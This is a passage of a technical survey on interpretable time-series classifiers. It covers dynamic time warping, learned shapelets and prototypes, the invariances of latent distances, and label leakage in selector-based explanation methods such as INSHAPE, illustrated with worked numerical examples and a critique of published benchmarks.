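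That is a sensible way to get good accuracy, but it makes the model harder to interpret. The height of a match matters for about 2,000 of its shapelets but not for the other 8,000 or so. Both kinds look the same when plotted, so the display has to label which kind each shapelet is.

These shapelets can also be *dilated*, meaning the program compares them with, for example, every second, fourth or eighth value. With a spacing of two, the shapelet (0, 2, 0) matches the segment (0, 9, 2, −5, 0) perfectly, although a reader who saw that segment shaded would be unlikely to see why.

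### Stretching in time

The shapelet (2, 0, 2) has two peaks with a single low step between them. One recording, (2, 0, 0, 2), contains the same pattern at a slightly slower pace, and another, (0, 2, 0, 0), contains just one peak. The shapelet fits each recording at two positions. The squared distances are 4 and 4 for the slower pattern, and 12 and 4 for the single peak. The smallest distance is 4 for both recordings, so it can't be used to tell a stretched copy of the shapelet from a recording that lacks one of the peaks. Z-normalising the shapelet and each segment doesn't help, because the smallest distance is then 3 for both.

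Dynamic time warping addresses this by aligning the two curves before comparing them. An alignment is a list of pairs $(i,j)$, each matching value $x_i of one curve with value $y_j$ of the other. The first pair matches the two first values, and the last pair matches the two last. Each new pair moves one step forward in one curve or both. The DTW distance is the smallest sum of squared differences between matched values over all such alignments.

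The number of alignments grows exponentially with length, so a program does not try them all. It fills in a table $C$ instead, where $C_{i,j}$ is the cost of the best alignment of the first $i$ values of $x$ with the first $j$ values of $y$:

$$C_{i,j}=(x_i-y_j)^2+\min\{C_{i-1,j-1},\;C_{i-1,j},\;C_{i,j-1}\},$$

with $C_{1,1}=(x_1-y_1)^2$. Cells in the first row or column have only one predecessor. The distance is the last entry, and retracing the choices from there recovers the alignment. For the shapelet (2, 0, 2), down the side, and the single peak, along the top, the table is:

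| | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **0** | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| **2** | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The DTW distance is 8, because the shapelet starts and ends at a peak and the recording does neither. For the slow pair of peaks the distance is 0, because the shapelet's one low value can match both low values in the recording. DTW therefore distinguishes the two cases, which the sliding window did not.

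This result requires aligning the shapelet with all four steps. If a program computes DTW only on windows of the shapelet's length, three steps, both recordings again have a distance of 4, because no such window contains both peaks of the slow pair.

DTW does not remove differences in height, so the shapelet (0, 2, 0) is still at distance 4 from both the doubled peak and the flat line. Timing can still affect the DTW distance too, because the first values of the two segments must be matched to each other, and so must the last values. An exercise in Grabocka's notes compares (0, 1, 0, −1, 0) with (1, 0, −1, 0, 0), which is the same wave one step earlier. The summed squared distance is 4. The DTW distance is 1, all from the first pair, because the second curve starts at its peak.

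DTW does remove differences in duration. If the recording were (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2), with six low steps between the peaks, its distance to the shapelet would still be 0. This is usually useful for handwriting or gestures, because a slow writer forms the same letters. It is a serious fault when the classes differ in the length of the gap. In bradycardia, an abnormally slow heartbeat, the beats may have a normal shape but come too far apart, and DTW would match such a recording to a healthy prototype with a distance close to 0. A later section covers an autoencoder study that tries to detect bradycardia.

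Programs often limit how far an alignment may stray from matching equal times, but Holder and Bagnall (2026) point out in *Soft-MSM* that DTW has no explicit penalty for stretching and can still warp erratically within that limit. They prefer *move-split-merge* (MSM), an older distance that adds a penalty of at least $c$ whenever the alignment advances in only one curve. Under MSM, the distance from (2, 0, 2) to a version with $n$ low steps in the gap is $(n-1)c$. A slow rhythm is therefore farther away than a slightly late beat, by an amount that depends on $c$.

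No choice of invariance is right for every task. The designer has to know whether a segment's height and duration help distinguish the classes. Readers also need to know which invariances the designer chose, because they can't tell from looking at the two curves.

### Shapelets and prototypes learned under warping

The first way to build warping into a learned explanation is to change the distance in the learned-shapelet objective. *Learning DTW-Shapelets for Time-Series Classification* (2016) replaces Euclidean distance with dynamic time warping (DTW), because a shapelet under Euclidean distance can't represent several segments that are warped copies of one another. It reports higher accuracy than existing methods on 11 UCR datasets and a synthetic one. This doesn't show that warping helps in general, because the synthetic dataset was the paper's own and the other 11 are a small part of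 the UCR archive.

Such a shapelet still takes part directly in the comparison, as condition 1 requires. But the shaded segment may be longer or shorter than the curve beside it, so the reader needs to see which parts correspond. *Learning DTW-Preserving Shapelets* instead learns shapelets without class labels so that the Euclidean distance between two series' *lists* of shapelet distances approximates the DTW distance between the series. The tolerance of warping is then a property of the whole list, and a plot of one shapelet beside its match does not show it.

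Learning a curve under DTW by gradient descent is awkward. A small change in the curve can switch the best alignment to a different one, and the gradient then jumps. Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, smooth this out by replacing the minimum in the recursion with

$$\min\nolimits^{\gamma}\{a_1,\dots,a_n\}=-\gamma\log\sum_{i}e^{-a_i/\gamma},\qquad \gamma>0.$$

The result takes every alignment into account, with far more weight on the cheap ones, and approaches ordinary DTW as $\gamma$ goes to zero. Its gradient has a simple form. If $A_{i,j}$ is the average weight of the alignments that match $x_i$ with $y_j$, then

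$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\,\text{soft-DTW}(x,y)=\sum_j 2(x_i-y_j)\,A_{i,j}.$$

Gradient descent therefore moves each value of the prototype towards the values that align with it.

The soft minimum in soft-DTW is never above the true minimum, whereas the one for learned shapelets is never below it. Two identical series (0, 0) have three possible alignments, each with a total distance of zero, so with $\gamma=1$ their soft-DTW is $-\ln 3\approx-1.10$. Displaying this number as a distance would confuse anyone who expected zero to mean "identical". According to Holder and Bagnall, Blondel and colleagues corrected this in 2021 by subtracting half of each series' soft-DTW with itself.

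The same tools can produce one prototype per class by averaging. A plain average blurs patterns that occur at different times. For example, the series (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0) average to (0, 1, 1, 0), a low, broad bump that neither series contains. *DTW barycentre averaging* (DBA) starts from an initial curve, often the plain average, and aligns every series with it. It then replaces each value of the curve with the mean of the values aligned to that point, and repeats both steps. To classify a new series, the program picks the class with the nearest average.

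These averages look more like members of the class, but a reader can't take their timing literally. In the example, (0, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 0) and the wider peak (0, 2, 2, 0) all have DTW distance zero to both series, so the position and width of the peak in the displayed prototype depend on where the algorithm happened to start.

Cuturi and Blondel compared DBA with averages learned under soft-DTW on 79 UCR datasets. For each dataset they averaged ten series drawn from one class, and repeated this ten times. Starting from random curves, soft-DTW with $\gamma=0.01$ gave an average closer to the series than DBA's on every dataset, as measured by ordinary DTW. With $\gamma=1$ it did so on only 41% of datasets, but the averages look better when plotted. On ECG200, a dataset of heartbeats, both DBA and soft-DTW with $\gamma=0.01$ produced a small kink that appears in none of the recordings, while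 the average for $\gamma=1$ followed the recordings closely.

This is a problem for condition 3, because the setting that scores better on the distance can produce the less realistic curve. A cardiologist might well mistake that kink for a clinical sign. Starting from the plain average often gave more realistic curves at low $\gamma$, though Cuturi and Blondel warn that these curves tend to pick up quirks of individual series.

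For classification, they chose $\gamma$ on separate validation data, and soft-DTW averages did at least as well as DBA averages on 75% of the datasets. Holder and Bagnall later made MSM differentiable in a similar way and reported significantly better nearest-average classification than with soft-DTW across 112 UCR datasets. Since their version also uses squared differences for matched values, the main change is the penalty for stretching. The result suggests that allowing stretching without a penalty discards useful information on many of these datasets, although it does not show which ones.

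Other methods learn the prototypes directly for classification instead of averaging. *Approximating DTW with a convolutional neural network on EEG data* (2023) describes a method by Chang and colleagues that learns one prototype per class, pushing the prototypes apart while keeping each representative of its class. To get a gradient, the method holds the best alignment fixed and differentiates the squared differences along it. DTWNet does something similar for the learned curves inside a neural network, according to *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023).

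The EEG paper then replaced DTW with a convolutional network trained to approximate it, and the learned prototypes classified sleep recordings more accurately. However, the account of what DTW ignores no longer strictly applies, because where the network's output differs from DTW's, the match has whatever invariances the network learned.

*Time Elastic Neural Networks* (2024) also learns its reference series, using a similarity measure derived from DTW. Training sets both a parameter that controls how quickly similarity falls as the difference between two values grows and an activation weight for each elementary unit, neither of which would appear in a plot of the reference series alone.

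### A recurrent network that imitates DTW

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Neural Networks and Dynamic Time Warping for Adaptive Time Series Classification*, published as a book chapter in 2026, turn the DTW recursion itself into a trainable network. They start from training series and shorten them by repeatedly merging the two most similar neighbouring values. The shortened series are the initial prototypes. For a prototype $p$ and a recording $x$, the network then updates

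$$h_t[j]=(x_t-p_j)^2+\min\{h_{t-1}[j],\;h_{t-1}[j-1]\}$$

at each time step, and the last entry after the last step is the distance. A recurrent network is one that carries such a state from step to step, so gradient descent can adjust the prototypes like any other weights. Finally, a softmax turns the distances into similarities, and each class adds up the similarities of its prototypes.

The formula has two options inside the minimum where DTW has three. Each step of the recording must match exactly one prototype value, though several consecutive steps can match the same value. For the recording (2, 0, 2, 2) and the unshortened prototype (2, 0, 0, 2), DTW gives 0, but this recursion gives 4 because the four steps must match the four prototype values one to one. Shortening the prototype to (2, 0, 2) brings the distance back to 0, which is why the method needs the shortening. Qu and colleagues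 call their network equivalent to DTW, but they describe this step as approximate in their derivation.

The shortening reduces both (2, 0, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2) to (2, 0, 2), so the horizontal axis of the prototype no longer measures time. Two rhythms at different rates could look the same to a reader.

The network also changes the recording's height before the comparison, by multiplying the input by learned weights and adding learned constants. For a single-channel recording, this amounts to one multiplier and one offset per prototype. If the multiplier is 2 and the offset is 0, the recording (0, 1, 0) matches the prototype (0, 2, 0) perfectly. But the recording (0, 2, 0) would become (0, 4, 0) and match poorly, so this is not scale invariance. To satisfy condition 3, the display would have to show the recording after this rescaling.

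Qu and colleagues tested the network on 85 UCR datasets and singled out 40 that they judged well suited to distance-based methods. On those 40, it beat the nearest-neighbour method with DTW on 34, tied on 5 and lost on 1. Against ROCKET, a strong classifier that uses random convolution filters, it won on 25, tied on 5 and lost on 10. These results are impressive, but the researchers chose the 40 datasets as favourable.

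They also trained on 1%, 10% and 100% of the training data from six datasets. With 10%, the network beat nearest-neighbour DTW on all six. On Wafer, which contains sensor readings from chip manufacturing, its accuracy was 96.2% against 92.6%. With 1%, it won on four datasets, three of them by less than one percentage point. With all the data, it was the most accurate of the five methods on two datasets, but on HandOutlines it reached 89.2% against 95.4% for InceptionTime, an ensemble of convolutional networks. Between 1% and 100% of the data, the network's accuracy rose more than that of nearest-neighbour DTW on all six datasets, though sometimes only slightly more. On Wafer, the gains were 9.6 and 9.3 percentage points.

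### What a latent distance leaves out

A display can at least show how DTW matched two segments. *Warping and Matching Subsequences Between Time Series* (2025) simplifies the alignment into a few corresponding segments, marks how much each one was compressed, and shades the remaining difference in amplitude. A cardiologist could then see that a beat matched only after being compressed to half its length, and decide whether that was acceptable.

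A distance between latent vectors offers no such alignment. In the network of Małkus and colleagues, the closest matches to a prototype are the stretches of series whose encodings lie nearest to it. The encoder's design and training together determined whether height, baseline or duration counts, without anyone specifying it, and the display doesn't show which of them do. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of image networks of this kind, describes the same problem with photographs, where a high similarity score does not reveal whether colour or shape produced it.

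An encoder can have an invariance that nobody intended. Suppose a toy encoder turns a segment $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ into the two numbers $\tanh(x_2-x_1)$ and $\tanh(x_2-x_3)$. Subtracting neighbours removes any offset exactly. The function tanh, which is common in neural networks, levels off near 1 for large inputs, so making a high peak even higher barely changes the output. The table gives the squared distance from the prototype (0, 2, 0) to the same peak at several heights.

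| Segment | Raw values | Z-normalised segments | Toy encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 4 | undefined | 1.86 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| (0, 6, 0) | 16 | 0 | 0.0026 |

The encoder separates the flat line from the peak, which the raw distance could not do for the doubled peak. But it barely distinguishes a normal peak from one three times as tall, and a reader who saw the two side by side could not tell that the encoder treats them as nearly the same.

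In larger networks, small design choices can also determine whether scale matters. In a convolutional encoder that has no constant terms and sets negative values to zero between layers, doubling the input doubles every latent vector. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, so it stays the same, but Euclidean distance changes. If the encoder has constant terms, doubling the input no longer exactly doubles the latent vectors or exactly preserves cosine similarity.

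The effect of stretching in time is less predictable because it depends more on the training data. Jacques, Tiganj and colleagues (2021), in *A deep convolutional neural network that is invariant to time rescaling*, report that ordinary convolutional networks need explicit training to handle other speeds. Their alternative stores the recent past on a logarithmic time scale, so playing a signal faster or slower only shifts its representation, and taking a maximum over positions removes the shift. *Temporal Transformer Networks* (2019) tested a plain network on synthetic signals with either one or two bumps. The network made no errors on unwarped signals, but its accuracy fell significantly when they were randomly warped. Both results concern the predicted label, which can stay correct even when the match with a particular prototype becomes much weaker.

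### Measuring the invariances

One can measure how sensitive a latent distance is to each property of a matched segment by changing one property at a time and plotting the score. The table above gives this measurement for height. For a trained network, the procedure starts with a recording and the segment that the network matched to a prototype.

To change the scale without creating a jump at the edges, draw a straight line $\ell_t$ from the segment's first value to its last, and replace each value $x_t$ by

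$$\ell_t+a\,(x_t-\ell_t).$$

At $a=1$ the segment is unchanged, at $a=2$ the peak doubles, and at $a=0$ only the line is left. The offset test adds a constant to the segment, with a short ramp on either side. The shift test moves the segment a few steps earlier or later. The stretching test resamples it by interpolation to, say, 0.5 to 2 times its length, moves the rest of the recording to fit, and trims the ends. Each test runs the network again after every change and records the match score. A flat curve means that the score does not depend on that property over the range tested, and a steeper curve means a stronger dependence.

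An ECG contains many similar beats, so if the program always reports the best match in the recording, it may switch to an untouched beat as soon as the altered one matches less well. The curve would then be flat and wrongly suggest invariance. Scoring the match at the altered segment's own position avoids this. If the program normalises the whole recording, scaling one beat also changes all the others, so it makes sense to run the test with both the original and the recomputed mean and standard deviation. The changes should also stay within the range seen in real recordings, because a network's response to a beat five times its normal length is weak evidence of how useful the network would be in a clinic.

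Whether a drop in the score is large depends on the scores of other segments, so it helps to plot the best scores from recordings of other classes on the same axes. If a beat stretched to twice its length still scores above all of them, duration is nearly irrelevant to matching that prototype. Testing one segment is not enough, because stretching may matter for one prototype and not for another.

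*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) is a precedent for images. It automatically altered the hue, saturation, shape, texture or contrast of photographs and measured how their similarity to each prototype changed in ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. For one prototype, a person would probably have looked for something green, but according to the measurements, the match depended on texture, contrast and shape, and hue was unimportant.

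No published study appears to do the same for the prototypes of a time-series network. Without one, someone inspecting a latent prototype can't tell whether a beat of half the height or twice the length would have matched equally well. The experiment only requires running an existing network repeatedly, without retraining or new data.

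## Shapelets that feed a deep classifier

A linear classifier on shapelet distances adds one term, $w_kM_k$, for each shapelet, so the weight shows whether a close match counts for or against a class. A deep network on the same distances has no such weight, because the effect of a close match with one shapelet can depend on how well the others match. For example, a network with only two hidden units can compute its score for class 1 as $|M_1-M_2|$. A slightly worse match with the first shapelet then lowers the score for a recording with distances 1 and 3, because it narrows the gap, but raises the score for a recording with distances 3 and 1.

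The first two conditions can still hold after this change, because the distances still come from the displayed curves and their best-matching windows. The fourth becomes much harder to check. Removing one distance shows how the score changes for that recording only, and the separate effects may not add up to the score. How much of the original explanation remains depends on where a design puts the deep network.

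### A network that only chooses the shapelets

ShapeNet (2021) uses a deep network to pick the shapelets and a simpler model to classify the series. Segments of different lengths are hard to compare, so an encoder turns each one into a vector of the same size. As *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) explains, the encoder trains with a *triplet loss*. This loss penalises the encoder unless two segments that belong together end up closer to each other than to a third that does not. ShapeNet then clusters the vectors and keeps the most representative segments. A support vector machine classifies each series by its distances to these segments, according to *INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026).

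The encoder therefore affects which curves appear but not how the model uses them, and with a linear support vector machine each curve still has a readable weight. But a short explanation that shows only the curves with the largest weights can leave out much of what the model uses. When Lee and colleagues restricted ShapeNet to the three shapelets with the largest weights, its average accuracy on the 128 UCR datasets fell from 72.1% to 34.4%. With the same restriction, the average accuracy of Grabocka and colleagues' learned shapelets fell from 62.6% to 40.3%.

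### A readable model with a deep partner

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on Time Series Classification Using Interpretability Gated Networks*, combine a linear shapelet classifier with a deep network that helps when the classifier's prediction is uncertain. They call the combination InterpGN and the interpretable shapelet classifier the *shapelet bottleneck model* (SBM).

The SBM learns separate shapelets for each channel, ten at each of six lengths. The two-channel heart recordings need 120, but DuckDuckGeese, which has 1,345 channels, needs 80,700. Instead of the smallest distance, the linear classifier receives

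$$p_k=\max_t e^{-(\epsilon\, d_{k,t})^2},$$

where $d_{k,t}$ is the Euclidean distance from shapelet $k$ to the window at position $t$, and $\epsilon$ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. A perfect match gives 1 and a distant one gives almost 0, so a positive weight means that the pattern's presence counts for the class.

This also means that training no longer rewards shapelets that drift away from the data. In the earlier example with one class at 0 and the other at 1, a shapelet at 3 gives values of 0.0001 and 0.018 (with $\epsilon=1$), so the classifier needs a very large weight to separate the classes. The difference between the two values is largest, at 0.73, when the shapelet is near 1.3. Because training penalises large weights, it now favours a shapelet close to the data. Wen and colleagues report that this version produced more realistic shapelets and higher accuracy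 than one that compares each distance with a learned threshold.

Some explanations still depend on which shapelets are missing. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the most important shapelet for a class may not look like anything in that class. In a dataset of eight hand gestures, the model can recognise one gesture because the recording lacks the shapelets of the other seven. They found this problem was more pronounced when there were only two classes.

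The gate measures how confident the SBM is. If $\hat r_c$ is the probability that the SBM gives to class $c$, then

$$\eta=\frac{C\sum_c \hat r_c^{\,2}-1}{C-1}.$$

The weight $\eta$ is 0 when all $C$ classes are equally likely and 1 when one class has all the probability. With three classes, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give $\eta=0.72$, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give $\eta=0.07$. The final scores are $\eta r+(1-\eta)z$, where $r$ and $z$ are the class scores of the SBM and the deep network.

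A softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly 1, so the deep network always contributes something. Wen and colleagues provide a threshold for $\eta$ above which the program ignores the deep network, but the default threshold is 1, so by default the program passes every sample on to the deep network. They also report a "utility rate" of 0.441 for the SBM, which appears to be the average value of $\eta$. An SBM that carries 44% of the weight for every recording could produce that average, but so could one that carries nearly all the weight for 44% of recordings and almost none for the others.

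The weight $\eta$ is also a poor guide to the SBM's influence on the prediction, because $\eta$ multiplies raw scores, which have no fixed scale. For example, if the SBM scores two classes 2 and 0, its probability for the first class is 88%, and $\eta$ is 0.58. If the deep network's scores are −6 and 0, the combined score is $0.58\times 2-0.42\times 6=-1.36$ for the first class and 0 for the second. The second class wins, even though the SBM scores the first class higher and has the larger weight.

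Wen and colleagues found that the combined prediction agreed with the SBM's when $\eta$ was high, and that a threshold of 0.5 lowered average accuracy by only 0.35 percentage points. That setting is much more interpretable than the default because every recording with $\eta$ above the threshold gets its label from the shapelets alone.

On the 30 UEA datasets, the SBM averaged 72.6%, the deep network alone 74.6% and the combination 76.0%. The gaps were much larger on some datasets. On Handwriting, the SBM reached 35.7%, the deep network 61.2% and the combination 61.7%, so the shapelets can explain little of what the combination gets right there.

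Wen and colleagues also tested whether the SBM's weights reflect its behaviour. They set one $p_k$ at a time to zero, measured the change in the predicted probability, and correlated the changes with the weights. The correlation was above 0.5 on most datasets. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because removing $p_k$ from a linear model changes the class score by exactly $w_kp_k$, which almost guarantees some correlation. The test also leaves out the deep network.

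### When the shapelets become one input among others

*ShapeFormer* (Le, Luo and colleagues, 2024) computes the difference between each shapelet and its best-matching segment, and passes these differences to a transformer, a network that repeatedly updates each of its inputs with a weighted mixture of the others. A difference holds more information than a distance because it can show where along the curve the shapelet and segment diverge. But once the transformer has mixed the differences, no single weight corresponds to any shapelet.

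*DE3S* (2025) describes a design with both class-specific shapelets, which the method finds before it trains the network, and a generic transformer module. Because the transformer module can affect the decision without using the shapelets, a recording might match a shapelet perfectly and still get its label from the transformer module.

SoftShape (2025) has a similar problem with segments of the input. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the network scores the segments by importance, but the low-scoring ones still pass through shared layers and contribute to the prediction. When Lee and colleagues modified the network to process only the top segments, its average accuracy on the UCR archive fell from 84.0% to 78.2%. The segments that a display would leave unshaded therefore accounted for almost six percentage points. However, Lee and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own model,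 and they limited the modified version to about the same share of the series as their model uses.

### INSHAPE: classify from the selected segments alone

Lee and colleagues designed INSHAPE so that the values of unselected segments cannot contribute to the classification. The network has no fixed library of shapelets; it selects segments from each recording and sets the rest of the recording to zero before classifying it. Conditions 1 and 3 hardly apply, because the model does not compare the segments with another curve. The explanation depends instead on the claim that nothing outside the selected segments affected the label.

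A standard algorithm, PELT, first divides the series at points where its behaviour changes. It chooses the boundaries that minimise

$$\sum_m c(s_m)+\beta\,|\mathcal T|,$$

where $c(s_m)$ is low if the values in segment $s_m$ are statistically alike, $|\mathcal T|$ is the number of boundaries, and $\beta$ is the price of each one. A low price breaks smooth trends into fragments, and a high price merges distinct patterns. On 18 UCR datasets, accuracy averaged 86.8% with PELT, compared with at most 79.9% when the segments had a fixed length.

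A small transformer, the *selector*, then reads each segment separately and outputs a probability $\pi_m$. The program draws a gate $g_m$ that is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise, which is a Bernoulli draw. Segments with a gate of 0 become runs of zeros, so the selected ones stay at their original positions. InceptionTime, the ensemble of convolutional networks mentioned earlier, supplies the architecture for the *predictor*, which classifies the result. Both parts train together to minimise

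$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L\big(y,\,h(x\odot g)\big)+\lambda\lVert g\rVert_0\big],$$

where $x\odot g$ is the masked series, $h$ is the predictor, $\mathcal L$ is the classification loss and the last term charges for what the selector keeps. A draw of 0 or 1 has no derivative, so the training uses an estimate of the gradient.

To describe whole classes, Lee and colleagues cluster the selected segments from the training data with a fast approximation of dynamic time warping. They treat the cluster centres as shapelets for the population and match each selected segment to the nearest one. The predictor never receives these centres as input, so displaying one beside a patient's heartbeat would break condition 1. To test the effect of using the centres as input, Lee and colleagues replaced every selected segment with its nearest centre and kept the zeros elsewhere. Average accuracy on the 18 datasets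 was 81.5%, about five percentage points lower than with the original segments.

The table shows average accuracy in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, in per cent.

| Model | 128 UCR datasets | 30 UEA datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Learned shapelets (Grabocka and colleagues) | 62.62 | 71.50 |
| ShapeNet | 72.13 | 63.06 |
| SBM | 73.75 | 72.77 |
| SoftShape, top segments only | 78.20 | – |
| InterpGN | 79.88 | – |
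| SoftShape, original | 84.00 | – |
| INSHAPE | 84.05 | 74.29 |

On the univariate datasets, INSHAPE matches the original SoftShape while using only part of each series, which is impressive if the selection is sound. Its advantage over the SBM, a readable model, is much smaller on the multivariate datasets, where it beat or equalled the SBM on 16 and lost on 14. The UCR figures are not comparable with most others in the literature, because Lee and colleagues replaced the archive's training and test split with the SoftShape paper's split of 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

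INSHAPE's explanations use few segments, but the segments are long relative to the series. In the UCR archive, it selects 2.4 segments per series on average, and together they cover 49% of the series. On the UEA datasets, the selected segments cover 55%.

The results for individual datasets need some caution. Lee and colleagues list ShapeNet at 98.2% on GestureMidAirD1, which has 26 classes and on which no other model exceeds 66%, but at 25.7% on Herring, which has only two classes. In one of their ablation tables, INSHAPE scores 86.0% on ECG5000, but in another it scores 96.0% with the same default design, and 86.0% is the score for a different dataset. Some columns seem to be misaligned with the dataset names, which would change the ranks and the counts of wins but not the averages.

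### Two peaks, 20 or 50 steps apart

Most shapelet models record how well each shapelet matches a series but not where it matches. Lee and colleagues tested the consequences on artificial series, each containing two peaks, 11 steps long, in background noise. In one dataset, the classes differ only in whether the peaks are 20 or 50 steps apart. In the other, they differ in whether the upward or the downward peak comes first.

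Four existing models did little better than guessing when the shapelet length was fixed at 11. On the spacing data, the SBM reached 55.2%, learned shapelets 53.1%, ShapeNet 50.7% and ShapeConv, a convolutional version of learned shapelets, 49.8%. On the order data, all four scored between 52% and 54%. Lee and colleagues report that INSHAPE did better on both datasets.

Better training would not have helped the four models. A shapelet that looks like a peak closely matches part of the series in both classes, so the smallest distance is practically the same whether the peaks are 20 or 50 steps apart. Replacing the linear classifier with a deep network would not help either, because these distances don't record the spacing. The network would also need the positions of the matches.

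A shapelet can still represent spacing if it is long enough to include both peaks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the same models can reach perfect accuracy with such shapelets, but they object that a long shapelet does not identify the important parts. In this dataset, though, a single curve with two peaks 20 steps apart shows the rule well, arguably better than INSHAPE's display of two shaded peaks. The peaks look the same in both classes, so only the positions of the shaded regions distinguish the classes in that display.

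### Can the selection carry the label?

Lee and colleagues say that INSHAPE's classification "depends exclusively on the selected segments". More precisely, the predictor receives the selected values and a pattern of zeros that shows where the selector dropped values. In the spacing test, the predictor could classify every series from that pattern alone, without using the peaks. This is a legitimate use of position, because the gap is a real property of the recording. But a selector can also use the pattern to encode a decision it has already made.

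Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example of this in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They trained L2X, an earlier method with a selector and a predictor, to choose a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from that one pixel. A single pixel is not enough to tell a 3 from an 8, so the selector must have classified the digit and encoded the class in its choice of pixel. Jethani and colleagues prove that this can be the best solution to the training problem. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a penalty on the number of selected features favours selecting at most one. INSHAPE's loss has the same form, but its paper does not cite this work.

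To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues use a test called EVAL-X, which trains a separate predictor on randomly masked images in which each pixel is visible with probability one half. This predictor can't learn the code because it never trains on the selector's masks. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, barely above guessing. INVASE, which draws Bernoulli gates as INSHAPE does, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

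INSHAPE has some protection that these methods lack. Its selector evaluates each segment separately, so it can't recognise the recording as a whole and then keep an arbitrary segment as a signal. For the same reason, it should largely avoid a second fault that Jethani and colleagues identify, in which one feature determines which others the selector keeps but doesn't appear in the explanation.

The selector can still encode the label in what it keeps. Suppose every class A recording has a spike in the middle, every class B recording has a dip there, and the rest is flat. The selector can keep the spikes and drop everything else, and the predictor can label any all-zero input B. This scheme classifies every recording correctly and keeps less of the input than one that also kept the dips. But the display for a class B recording would be blank, even though the dip determined its label.

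*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) derives the exact requirement for avoiding leakage. The probability of a selection may depend on the selected values, but not on the label or on any value left out. INSHAPE doesn't meet this requirement, because its selector drops a segment based on the values it then hides. PELT causes a smaller violation. It ends each segment where the series changes, so the length of a selected segment reveals something about the hidden values that follow.

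The published figures suggest that this happens in practice. In one ablation, Lee and colleagues replaced InceptionTime with ModernTCN as the predictor. On ItalyPowerDemand, which has two classes, that version selected an average of 0.71 segments per series and was 94.1% accurate. Across the 219 test series, this amounts to 155 selected segments and 206 correct labels. At least 64 series therefore had no selected segment. Only 13 labels were wrong, so the model must have labelled at least 51 series correctly from an input of all zeros. For those series, the selector effectively did the classification and the explanation was blank.

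With InceptionTime, the average on this dataset was 1.14 segments, which doesn't show whether any series were blank. The possibility of a code also weakens the test with cluster centres, because replacing the selected values left the zeros in place. Part of the remaining 81.5% accuracy could have come from the positions of those zeros.

Jethani and colleagues propose a remedy, REAL-X, which trains the predictor on random masks so that it never learns to infer the label from the selector's choices. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8%, and 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists also ranked the explanations that four methods gave for 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

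Oosterhuis and colleagues reply that this does not remove the cause, because the selector still receives the whole input before choosing. It could, for example, pick a label and then show only the genuine evidence that favours it. Their alternative reveals the input in stages, where each choice depends only on what is already visible and nothing visible can be hidden again. For an ECG, the program would have to start with the same stretch of every recording, or a random one, and use it to choose what to reveal next. They prove that this procedure cannot leak hidden values, though it may need to reveal uninformative stretches.

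EVAL-X would be a simple first check for INSHAPE. It would train a second predictor on recordings with randomly dropped segments, then use it to classify from INSHAPE's selections. This predictor should still succeed on the spacing data, because the distance between two peaks can be measured when both are visible, but it could only guess on the blank ItalyPowerDemand recordings.

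## Whole-series prototypes learned with an autoencoder

INSHAPE keeps parts of each recording and doesn't compare them with anything. An autoencoder prototype network instead compresses the whole recording into one latent vector and classifies it by that vector's distances from a few learned reference vectors. A decoder then turns each reference vector into a curve that the reader can look at. The display doesn't shade any part of the recording, so condition 2 holds trivially, but the reader has to guess which part of the curve matters.

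### Four loss terms

In the image network of Li and colleagues, the encoder $f$ turns an input $x$ into a vector $z=f(x)$ of $q$ numbers, and $g$ is the decoder. With trainable prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_m$ in the same latent space, the score for class $k$ is

$$s_k=\sum_j w_{k,j}\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2,$$

followed by a softmax. For handwritten digits, the encoder reduces 784 pixels to 40 numbers, and there are 15 prototypes. All parts train together to minimise

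$$E+\lambda R+\lambda_1R_1+\lambda_2R_2 .$$

$E$ is the usual classification loss. $R$ is the mean squared difference between each training input and its reconstruction $g(f(x))$, so it teaches the decoder to draw. The other two terms connect the prototypes to the data:

$$R_1=\frac1m\sum_j\min_i\lVert p_j-f(x_i)\rVert^2,\qquad R_2=\frac1n\sum_i\min_j\lVert f(x_i)-p_j\rVert^2 .$$

$R_1$ pulls every prototype towards some encoded training example, and $R_2$ pulls every encoded example towards some prototype. Suppose the latent space is a line, with encoded examples at 0, 1 and 9 and prototypes at 0 and 1. $R_1$ is zero because each prototype sits on an example, but $R_2$ is 64/3 because the example at 9 is far from both prototypes. Moving the second prototype to 9 keeps $R_1$ at zero and reduces $R_2$ to 1/3.

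Li and colleagues showed the effect of both terms on pictures of cars seen from 11 angles. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images. Without $R_2$, some prototypes resembled each other and the set did not cover all the data. The full network labelled 93.5% of the test cars correctly, compared with 94.2% for a similar network without prototypes. On the digits, both kinds of network labelled about 99.2% correctly.

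To save time, the program computes the minimum in $R_1$ only over the current random batch, which for the digits is 250 of 55,000 images. The nearest example therefore changes from step to step, so a prototype tends to settle among several examples rather than exactly on one.

### A label by elimination

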